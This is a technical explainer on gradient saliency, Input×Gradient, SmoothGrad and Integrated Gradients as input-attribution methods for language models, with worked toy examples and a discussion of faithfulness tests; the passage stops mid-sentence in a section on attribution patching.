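# Gradient Saliency and Input×Gradient as Attribution Methods for Language Models

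## How a language model writes text and what attribution asks

Gradient saliency and Input×Gradient are two methods for estimating how much each word of a text influenced what a language model wrote next. Both take the derivative of a score in the model's output with respect to the numbers that represent each input word, and use it to give each word a single score. They are among the oldest methods of input attribution, which traces an output back to parts of the input, and among those that need the least computation. Interpreting their scores correctly requires some knowledge of how a language model turns text into numbers and numbers back into text.

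### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer, a small program that comes with the model, first cuts the text into tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. For example, a tokenizer can split "spending" into "_sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). An attribution method that scores tokens will then give the word two scores.

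Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The embeddings are the rows of a large table, and the model starts by looking up the row for each token in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the usual design for language models. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention blocks carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, feed-forward blocks process each position separately, and every block adds its result to the running vector at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a second table to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

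A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Papers often use the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, which is 0 for a certain token and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The first token's log-probability is about −0.41.

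### One token at a time

All of that computation yields a single next token. The program that runs the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. Each such prediction is a generation step. If x is the prompt, y_t is the token from step t, and y_<t is the generated prefix (the output tokens already written before step t), the probability of the whole response y is the product over all steps:

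p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a translation as an example. The prompt asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". Suppose that each French word is one token and that the model gave the four tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7 as it wrote them. Multiplying these gives the response a probability of about 0.48. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, here about −0.74, which is easier to work with when a response has several hundred tokens and its probability is extremely small. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores responses this way, adding the log-probabilities of the reasoning, the answer and the end-of-sequence token.

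Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each step is a classification problem in which the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain a single step. Explaining the whole response is harder. An image classifier has one output, but a generated token is, as Nguyen stresses, an output at one step and an input at all later steps. When the model predicts "noir", its input includes both the English sentence and the words "Le chien est".

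### Gradients

Suppose someone wants to explain one number, the target score, such as the logit or the log-probability of "noir". That number depends on every entry of every embedding in the input. Nudge one entry slightly and leave the rest alone: the change in the target score, divided by the size of the nudge, is the slope for that entry. A slope of 3 means that raising the entry by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.03. The gradient at a token is the vector of these slopes, one for each entry of the token's embedding. For small changes δ_i to the embeddings, the gradients g_i predict the new target score F:

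F(e + δ) ≈ F(e) + Σ_i g_i · δ_i

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The prediction is accurate near the actual input, but swapping one word for another can change the input by a large amount.

The method computes slopes with respect to embeddings because tokens do not vary smoothly. The word "black" cannot be increased slightly, and Miglani and colleagues note that the table lookup that turns a token into its embedding has no derivative. The method then combines each token's many slopes into one score.

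Nudging the entries one by one would take a separate run of the model for each, and a long prompt can have millions of them. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train neural networks, computes the gradient for all input tokens in one backward pass. The model first runs forward to compute the target score. The algorithm then works back from that score layer by layer, multiplying slopes according to the chain rule of calculus, until it has the slope for every entry of every token. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on one example, using a single workstation graphics card. Their backward pass is so quick partly because it leaves out the slopes for the model's own parameters, which only training needs. A backward pass differentiates one number, so the analyst has to choose a single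 target score first.

### What attribution asks

Input attribution is used to identify which input tokens influenced an output, and how much. It does not show how the model got from one to the other. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes distinguish it on these grounds from circuit analysis, which looks for the components inside the model that carry out a computation. The practical uses of attribution are mostly diagnostic. Nguyen describes someone whose model has put an invented fact into a summary and who needs to know whether it came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. Gradient saliency reports the size of the gradient at a token, which is a measure of sensitivity, while Input×Gradient takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which gives a signed estimate of the token's contribution.

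Even a well-defined method leaves partly open whether the question is which tokens helped to predict a word or where the word's meaning came from. In the French example, "Le chien est" is a good answer to the first question for "noir", since a French adjective fits well after those words, but the right answer to the second is "black". Nguyen got both answers with the same attribution method, model and response. The scores concentrated on the French prefix when prefix tokens were eligible for a score, and on "black" when only prompt tokens were.

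The gradient methods came to language from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated the score of an image class with respect to the pixels of one image, took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as a class saliency map. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar earlier technique. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) applied the idea to film reviews. Their network classified a review as positive or negative, and they then ranked its words and sentences with one backward pass, using the dot product of embedding and gradient. A separate classifier given only the three top-ranked sentences classified 82.6% of the reviews correctly, compared with 83.0% for full reviews and 77.2% for three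 random sentences. Ferrando and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2016), alongside the image work, for the use of gradients on neural language models. In 2023, Miglani and colleagues at Meta AI extended Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, to large language models that write free text.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Attribution scores usually appear as coloured text, and readers find a map persuasive when it highlights the words they would have picked. This agreement with what a person expects is called plausibility. Faithfulness is a different property, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction between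 what the model does and what a human would do with the same input.

An attribution map can be accurate about the model and still look wrong to a reader. Bau Lab's notes give the example of a model that writes "The key to the cabinets are". The verb should agree with "key", so a reader would expect the map to highlight that word. A map with most of its weight on "cabinets" may still be exactly right, because a model that matched the verb to the nearer, plural noun would make this mistake. If so, a map that highlighted "key" would look right but hide the cause of the error.

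This is why comparing a map with human annotations cannot show whether it is faithful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that, for whole sentences, agreement with reference texts does not confirm that the selected sentences influenced what the model generated. Shanklin and colleagues give the examples of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and an American lender who has to state the principal reasons for turning down a loan. Both need to know the model's actual grounds, including any that are hard to defend.

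### The deletion test

Researchers have no ground-truth list of the tokens a model depended on, so they usually test an attribution by removing the tokens with the highest scores and measuring how far the target score falls.

To apply the deletion test to a generated response, the tester ranks the prompt tokens by attribution score and replaces the top group with something uninformative, such as end-of-sequence tokens (Walker and Ewetz) or vectors of zeros (Liu and colleagues). The model then runs on the altered prompt, and the tester records the probability it now gives to the original response. The tester repeats this with each successive group until all the tokens have been replaced. Nguyen insists on scoring the original response, because letting the model write a new one to the altered prompt would measure something different. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which applies the test to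 models that read images as well as text, divides the tokens into at most 20 groups, so even a very long input needs no more than 21 runs.

The outcome is a falling curve, and RISE is the area under it. (The name comes from an attribution method for images whose authors introduced this test along with it in 2018.) *Tracing the Evidence* first rescales the curve so that the intact input counts as 1 and the fully damaged input as 0. An invented example with four equal groups shows how the area separates a good ranking from a poor one:

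| Share of tokens removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Poor ranking | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.76 |

If the top-ranked tokens really mattered, the curve drops early and the area is small, so a lower RISE is better.

RISE uses only the order of the tokens, while MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring) also uses the sizes of their scores. At each stage, MAS compares the height of the curve, r, with the share m of the total attribution (in absolute value) on the remaining tokens. It adds the mismatch |r − m| to the curve before taking the area, and lower is better, as with RISE. Suppose the method that produced the good ranking had given all four groups nearly equal scores. The remaining shares would be about 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, far above the actual curve in the middle, so MAS would be about 0.5,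 compared with 0.24 for RISE.

The third common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), whose sign convention differs between papers. Liu and colleagues remove the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, record the change in the log-probability of the correct next token each time, and combine the three changes into one figure. They count a fall as negative, so a more negative AOPC is better. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order and reports a normalized AOPC, for which higher is better.

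Bau Lab's notes call the removal of tokens "ground truth", which seems too strong, partly because reasonable versions of the test can disagree. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the top tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the top tokens remain. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures can disagree when a prompt states a fact twice, because deleting one copy changes little, while keeping only that copy may be enough for the answer.

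The other reason is that the text has been damaged. Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to the gaps need not reflect how it handled the full text. Part of any fall in the score may come from the input being unusual. Comparing two methods on the same prompts with the same replacement only partly addresses this, because the methods delete different words and some gaps are more unusual than others.

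## Gradient saliency as a measure of sensitivity

Gradient saliency scores a token by the size of its gradient. If F is the target score and e_i is the embedding of token i, the gradient is

g_i = ∂F/∂e_i

A model whose embeddings have 4,096 entries gives 4,096 slopes per token, and a coloured map needs a single number. The usual way to get one, which Ferrando and colleagues describe, is to take a norm, a measure of the overall size of a vector:

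S_i = ‖g_i‖_p = (Σ_k |g_ik|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes. With p = 2 it is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector. Liu and colleagues use the L2 norm of the target logit's gradient and call it Semantic Scope. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the sum of squared slopes, which ranks tokens in the same order as the L2 norm. The mean absolute slope is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries, so it gives the same ranking as the L1 norm. The signed sum of the slopes is not a norm, because slopes of opposite sign cancel.

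Suppose a toy model with two-entry embeddings receives a prompt of two tokens, A = (2, 1) and B = (1, −1). At step 1, when the model predicts its first output token, backpropagation gives a gradient of (1, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B. The L2 saliencies are √(1² + 0²) = 1 for A and √(0² + 2²) = 2 for B, so the target score is twice as sensitive to B. Here the L1 norm, the mean absolute slope and the signed sum are also twice as large for B as for A, while the sum of squared slopes is four times as large.

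### The largest response to a small nudge

The L2 norm of the gradient determines how much a small nudge to token i can raise the target score. A nudge δ changes the score by about g_i · δ = ‖g_i‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient g_i and the nudge. Since cos θ is at most 1, a nudge of length ε can raise the score by at most ε‖g_i‖ to first order, and a nudge along the gradient reaches this limit. Liu and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

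Moving B by 0.01 in the direction (0, 1) raises the target score by about 0.02. Moving it the opposite way lowers the score by the same amount, and moving it in the direction (1, 0) does not change the score. Moving A by 0.01 in any direction changes the score by at most about 0.01.

Other reductions measure slightly different kinds of sensitivity. The L1 norm gives the largest response when every entry may move by up to ε at once, while the signed sum gives the response to adding ε to every entry.

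The typical response can be much smaller than the worst case. For a nudge of length ε in a random direction, the root-mean-square response is ε‖g_i‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in g_i. With 4,096 entries, that is one sixty-fourth of the maximum. But d is the same for every token, so ranking tokens by L2 norm gives the same order as ranking them by either root-mean-square or maximum response.

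### How the choice of norm can reorder tokens

Suppose two other tokens, P and Q, have gradients (3, 0) and (2, −2).

| Reduction | P: (3, 0) | Q: (2, −2) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 3 | 4 | Q |
| Mean absolute slope | 1.5 | 2 | Q |
| L2 norm | 3 | 2.83 | P |
| Signed sum | 3 | 0 | P |

The L1 norm gives more weight than the L2 norm to gradients that are spread over many entries. The two norms are equal when only one entry is nonzero, but in a real model the L1 norm can be 64 times the L2 norm, as happens when a gradient has 4,096 entries of the same nonzero size.

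One reason to prefer the L2 norm is that rotating the embedding space doesn't change it. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network, one can rotate a layer's output and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes. Token embeddings are close to this case, since a transformer processes them mainly through weight matrices. Rotating the toy embedding space by 45 degrees turns P's gradient into (2.12, 2.12) and Q's into (2.83, 0). The L1 norms become 4.24 and 2.83, so their order reverses even though the model computes the same thing. The L2 norms stay at 3 and 2.83.

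The signed sum is harder to defend for raw gradients. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat et al., 2017) discusses the sign of a slope for image classifiers. When handwritten digits are always white, a positive slope means that a brighter pixel is evidence for the digit. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give slopes of opposite sign, and absolute values produced clearer maps. A single embedding entry usually has no fixed meaning comparable to "brighter", so the sum of thousands of these slopes is hard to interpret. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2025) does sum signed entries, but it uses Integrated Gradients, which first multiplies each averaged slope by the embedding's difference from a reference input.

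### Why sensitivity is not contribution

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sensitivity, which the L2 norm of the gradient measures, from contribution, which Input×Gradient estimates. For example, the linear score F = 3u + v equals 10.3 when u = 0.1 and v = 10. F is three times as sensitive to u as to v, but v contributes 10 of the 10.3.

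Saliency also has no sign, so a token that supports the output and one that works against it can get the same score. If B's gradient were (0, −2), its saliency would still be 2. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.2 1B reads an instruction like those in system prompts. The logit of "truthful" has its highest saliency at the word "deceive". The norm would be just as large whether "deceive" raised or lowered that logit, so we can't conclude from it that the instruction about deceiving pushed the model towards "truthful".

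The formula also leaves out the token's own embedding, which affects the score only through the gradient, computed at the actual input. The score does not account for the embedding's distance from zero or any other reference input, so a nudge of a given length counts the same for every token. In the toy model, A's embedding has length 2.24 and B's has length 1.41, so a nudge of length 0.1 moves A by about 4% of its length and B by about 7%.

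The most important difference for text is that the worst-case nudge usually doesn't reach the embedding of a real token. Suppose the only other word that would fit the prompt has the embedding (3, −1). Replacing B with this word changes the embedding by (2, 0), so the predicted change in the target score is (0, 2) · (2, 0) = 0. Replacing A with it changes the embedding by (1, −2), so the predicted change is (1, 0) · (1, −2) = 1. B has twice the saliency, but only replacing A is predicted to change the score, though this estimate is rough for a step as large as a word swap.

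A saliency of 2 therefore does not represent a token's share of the target score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists completeness among the properties that raw saliency lacks, meaning that the scores do not sum to the difference in target score between the real input and a reference input. A low score also does not prove that a token is irrelevant, because the gradient can be close to zero at a token that matters a great deal.

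Saliency is still useful for deciding what to test. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the same Llama model completes a description of a person's politics. Saliency is highest at "Columbia" for the prediction "liberal" and at "the South" for "conservative". That suggests a possible bias, which someone could check by changing the place names and running the model again.

### Why raw maps look noisy

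Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with high scores on seemingly random pixels. The equivalent in text is a high score on a word with no apparent bearing on the output. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The map may be accurate, with the network relying on those scattered pixels. Or the gradient may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the input, so that its value at one point is a poor guide to its value nearby.

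A function of one variable shows how the second could happen. Let F(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its graph stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, which has slope 1, but its own slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11. At a point where the slope is 11, that value is correct, but it predicts the change in F only when x changes by much less than 0.001.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for such swings in a real network by moving a photograph a very short way in a random direction and tracking the slopes for one pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the slopes changed substantially. Smilkov and colleagues attribute this partly to ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero, and to ordinary training, which does nothing to keep slopes smooth. Many language models use activation functions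 without corners, which removes the first cause but not the second. The slope in the sine example swings even though the function has no corners. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, attribute such swings to gradient shattering, the tendency of slopes at neighbouring inputs to become less alike as networks get deeper.

Smilkov and colleagues offered their explanation as a conjecture. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

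### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, replaces the gradient at one point with an average over its neighbourhood. For a language model, the procedure adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and takes the mean:

ḡ_i = (1/n) Σ_k g_i(e + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²I)

In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 covers several full waves. The swings cancel, so the average slope is almost exactly 1.

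The averaging has to come before the norm. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the mean of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's output averaged over noise around that point. The mean of the absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the sine example, that mean would be about 6.4, so most of the noise would remain in the score.

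Even when done in the right order, SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the model rather than the model itself. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups it with other methods that replace the model with a smooth surrogate to improve how maps look. The surrogate may better predict the effect of a change as large as swapping a word, which could span many small fluctuations in the model's output. But SmoothGrad adds noise equally in all directions around each embedding, and almost all of the resulting points don't correspond to any token. Unlike a slightly noisy photograph, which is still recognisably a photograph, a noisy embedding is an input the model never receives in normal use.

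Smilkov and colleagues chose the method's two settings, the noise level and the number of samples, by eye because they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. Fifty samples need 50 forward and backward passes. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on one example, that would take nearly five seconds per generated token instead of a tenth of a second.

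### SmoothGrad on language models

The evidence from text is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on classifiers built from BERT, which reads text but does not generate it. On film reviews, SmoothGrad raised the correlation between token scores and human ratings of each word's sentiment from 0.441 to 0.484. On two tasks where the scores should pick out named entities, SmoothGrad was slightly better on one (0.960 against 0.949, where 0.5 is chance) and slightly worse on the other (0.664 against 0.670). All three comparisons measure agreement with human labels, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness. In a fourth experiment, the researchers masked the top-scored tokens in 200 product descriptions and measured the error in a model's price predictions, and the two methods performed about equally well.

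Nguyen and colleagues used attribution to choose three influential tokens at a time, then used the effect of masking them to build a vector that steers the model's internal activations towards better answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on three tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to context was 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens, 55.4% with the plain gradient and 58.2% with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on all three tests. This evidence is indirect, because a token can be useful for steering even if the original output depended more on other tokens.

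Achtibat and colleagues report much less favourable results. For LLaMA 2-7b, they deleted tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between the resulting curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. For the other two models, they measured how often the top-scored token lay inside the correct answer to a question.

| Model and task | Measure | Random | Input×Gradient | SmoothGrad |
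|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | Area | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | Area | −0.07 | 0.18 | −2.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Top token in answer | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | Top token in answer | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The negative area on Wikipedia means that deleting the tokens SmoothGrad ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than deleting those it ranked highest. The gain on film reviews is small compared with the 2.50 scored by the researchers' own method. They had searched for good SmoothGrad settings on part of the data, so a poorly chosen noise level probably doesn't explain these results.

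The table has no column for plain gradient saliency, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the averaging. The name SmoothGrad also doesn't specify how a study turns the averaged gradient into a token score. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021), for example, takes the dot product with the embedding, which makes its SmoothGrad a smoothed variant of Input×Gradient.

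## Input×Gradient as an estimate of contribution

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the target score can respond to a small nudge at a token. Input×Gradient estimates the effect of one specific change, which is setting the token's whole embedding to zero. The estimate comes from the same linear approximation as before, the first-order Taylor expansion F(e + δ) ≈ F(e) + Σ_j g_j · δ_j. Setting token i's embedding to zero means choosing δ_i = −e_i and leaving every other token alone. Only one term of the sum remains, so the expected loss of target score is

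F(e) − F(e with e_i = 0) ≈ e_i · g_i

The right-hand side is the Input×Gradient score. It needs the same single backward pass as saliency, plus one dot product per token.

In the toy model, token A has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 0) at step 1, so its Input×Gradient score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = +2. Token B has the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (0, 2), so its score is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2. Zeroing A should lower the target score by about 2, and zeroing B should raise it by about 2. A positive score therefore marks a token that raises the target score, and a negative score marks one that lowers it. The sign refers only to this effect, so if the target score is the logit of a false answer, a positive score means that the token favoured the false answer.

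The two scores are equal in size, although B's saliency is twice A's. The dot product equals ‖e_i‖ ‖g_i‖ cos θ, where θ is now the angle between the token's embedding and its gradient. For A this is 2.24 × 1 × 0.89, and for B it is 1.41 × 2 × (−0.71). A's gradient is smaller, but its embedding is longer and closer to the gradient's direction. A token whose embedding is at right angles to its gradient gets a score of zero, however high its saliency.

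Denil and colleagues used Input×Gradient on film reviews in 2014. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) credits the method to Shrikumar and colleagues, who proposed it to sharpen attribution maps of images.

### When the scores are exact

The estimate is exact for a linear model, F = Σ_i w_i · e_i + c. The gradient at token i is w_i everywhere, and setting the token's embedding to zero removes e_i · w_i from the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people routinely debug linear models by examining each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. They call the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point for deep networks, where the gradient replaces the coefficients. But a deep network's gradient can change as the embedding moves from its real value to zero, and the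 gradient at the real value does not capture that change.

In some non-linear networks the scores still have the right total. Take a network with two inputs, u and v, and two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero:

F(u, v) = 2 · ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(v − u)

At u = 3 and v = 1, the first unit outputs 4 and the second outputs 0, so the network's output F is 8. The slope of F is 2 for both inputs. The Input×Gradient scores are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 2 = 2, which sum to F.

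This is a case of Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The network has no biases (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), so doubling both inputs doubles the output. More generally, F(αe) = αF(e) for any positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives

Σ_i e_i · g_i = F(e)

The same holds for any network built only from weight matrices and ReLUs, at any input where the gradient exists.

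Adding a bias breaks the rule. If the first unit becomes ReLU(u + v − 1), the output at the same input falls to 6. The slopes are still 2, so the scores still sum to 8. FullGrad, which *LibraGrad* (2024) describes as an extension of Input×Gradient, also multiplies each bias by its gradient. Here that adds −1 × 2 = −2 and brings the total to 6. But a bias is not part of the prompt, so a map of the prompt cannot show the −2.

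### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a different repair, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path instead of computing it only at the end. The path starts at a reference input r, which stands for missing information, and ends at the real input e:

IG_i = (e_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(r + α(e − r)) dα

g_i(…) is the gradient at token i when the model receives the blended input in the brackets. That input is the reference at α = 0 and the real input at α = 1. At α = 0.5, every embedding is halfway between its reference and real values.

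With (0, 0) as the reference, the first unit in the network with the bias is off for the first quarter of the path, until u + v reaches 1, and the slopes there are 0. The slopes are 2 for the other three quarters, so the average slope is 1.5. This gives scores of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for u and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 for v. They sum to 6, the difference between the output at the real input (6) and at the reference (0).

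That property is completeness:

Σ_i IG_i = F(e) − F(r)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point of the path, F changes at the rate Σ_i (e_i − r_i) · g_i, and adding up these changes gives the total difference in F between the start and the end. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues value it most where people use the model's numerical output itself, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

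A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points:

IG_i ≈ (e_i − r_i) · (1/m) Σ_k g_i(r + (k/m)(e − r)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 1, the only point is the real input. If the reference is also zero, the formula reduces to e_i · g_i, so Input×Gradient is the one-step version of Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. More steps bring the total closer to the correct value of 6:

| Steps | Score for u | Score for v | Total |
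|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Input×Gradient) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 4.56 | 1.52 | 6.08 |
| Exact integral | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large.

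Hesse and colleagues proved that Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree exactly when the reference is zero and the network satisfies F(αe) = αF(e) for positive α. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor does not change its gradient, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the input. They also measured the mean absolute relative difference between the two methods' scores in image classifiers. It was 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet-50. In versions trained without biases, the difference was 1.2% or less, and top-5 accuracy was lower by at most 1.4 percentage points.

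Removing the biases from a transformer would not have the same effect, because its attention blocks contain a softmax, which does not scale with its input, and its normalization layers cause further errors. The two methods can therefore give quite different scores for a language model, even one without biases.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how a method divides it among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(u, v) at u = 1 and v = 3, with a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives u the whole output of 1 and v nothing, because u is the smaller input all along the path. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over the different orders in which the inputs could change from reference to real value, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

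The same function shows that scores can sum to the correct total without each one correctly estimating the effect of removing its input. Since min(u, v) = v − ReLU(v − u), a ReLU network without biases can compute it, and Input×Gradient also gives scores of 1 for u and 0 for v. But setting either input to zero reduces the minimum to zero, so removing v lowers the output by 1 even though its score is 0.

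### What a zero embedding means

Both methods compare the prompt with a reference, which for Input×Gradient is a vector of zeros. For an image classifier, zeros usually represent a black picture, which is a valid input and a natural way to represent the absence of content. In ordinary text, however, no word has an all-zero embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that zeros are not a valid input to a text network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector can stand for a completely unimportant word.

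That defence depends on how the model was trained, and the position of zero is partly a matter of convention. Suppose an engineer adds (−2, 0) to every embedding in the toy model and makes the first layer subtract it again. The altered model has the same outputs and gradients as the original for every text, so saliency does not change. But A's embedding is now (0, 1), so its Input×Gradient score drops from +2 to 0, while B's score is still −2.

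Hesse and colleagues warn that a zero reference tends to give lower scores to features that are already close to zero, which can be misleading. In a language model, this would lower the scores of informative tokens whose embeddings have small norms. Zeroing a token's embedding also leaves its position in the sequence, so later positions can still use whatever the model computes there.

An analyst can choose a different reference by replacing e_i with the difference e_i − r_i:

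F(e) − F(e with e_i = r_i) ≈ (e_i − r_i) · g_i

This estimates how much the target score would fall if the reference replaced the token. Suppose the toy model's end-of-text token has the embedding (1, 1), and let a third reference be the word with the embedding (3, −1), which would also fit the prompt.

| Reference | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | +2 | −2 |
| End-of-text token (1, 1) | +1 | −4 |
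| Another fitting word (3, −1) | −1 | 0 |

The gradients are the same in every row, but A supports the output compared with a zero vector and works against it compared with the other word, so a score of +2 is incomplete unless the reference is stated.

The candidates have different drawbacks. Padding tokens are filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. Models usually ignore them in training, so their embedding may have no learned meaning. Miglani and colleagues warn that padding can also make the text unnatural, as gaps do in the deletion test. Models learn that an end-of-text token marks the end of a document, so putting one in the middle of a sentence gives the model misleading information instead of no information.

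Miglani and colleagues recommend a replacement that suits the context, such as another city for a city. For a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, they suggest alternatives including Sarah, Seattle and doctor. Replacing Palm Coast with Seattle keeps the prompt natural but measures only the difference between the two cities, which might both support the same prediction. To reduce the dependence on one alternative, the software also accepts a set of replacements. Miglani and colleagues designed these options for methods that replace words and rerun the model, but the same choice arises when a gradient is used to estimate the effect.

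A trained mask comes closest to a general "no information" token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all make a model extrapolate beyond its training data. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, is trained to reconstruct text in which a special mask token has replaced a random share of the words, so missing words are a normal part of its input. A token's attribution is defined as the fall in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token. This method requires a model trained with such a mask. A standard language model trained only to predict the next token doesn't have one, and adding an untrained mask would again make the model extrapolate beyond its training data.

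The gradient estimate can be inaccurate even with a good reference. Madsen and colleagues note that a gradient can approximate the effect of removing a token only if the model is nearly linear over a change that large, and ordinary training does not encourage such linearity. With a trained mask, it is safer to replace the token and measure the result, which takes one extra forward pass per token.

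The reference also affects what the Integrated Gradients total means. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a target score near zero, so that the attribution scores sum to approximately the target score for the real input. This is often possible for an image class's probability, but a language model's log-probability is rarely near zero on an uninformative prompt. If a token has a log-probability of −9.4 after the reference and −0.4 after the real prompt, the attribution scores sum to 9, which is the increase from the reference to the real prompt.

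### Attribution patching

Researchers who study a model's internals use the same calculation under the name attribution patching. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the first run with one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) copied from the second. If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" drops sharply, that component carried information about the country. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, and a large model has many components.

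Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give the formula under the name Input×Gradient and describe it as a Taylor approximation:

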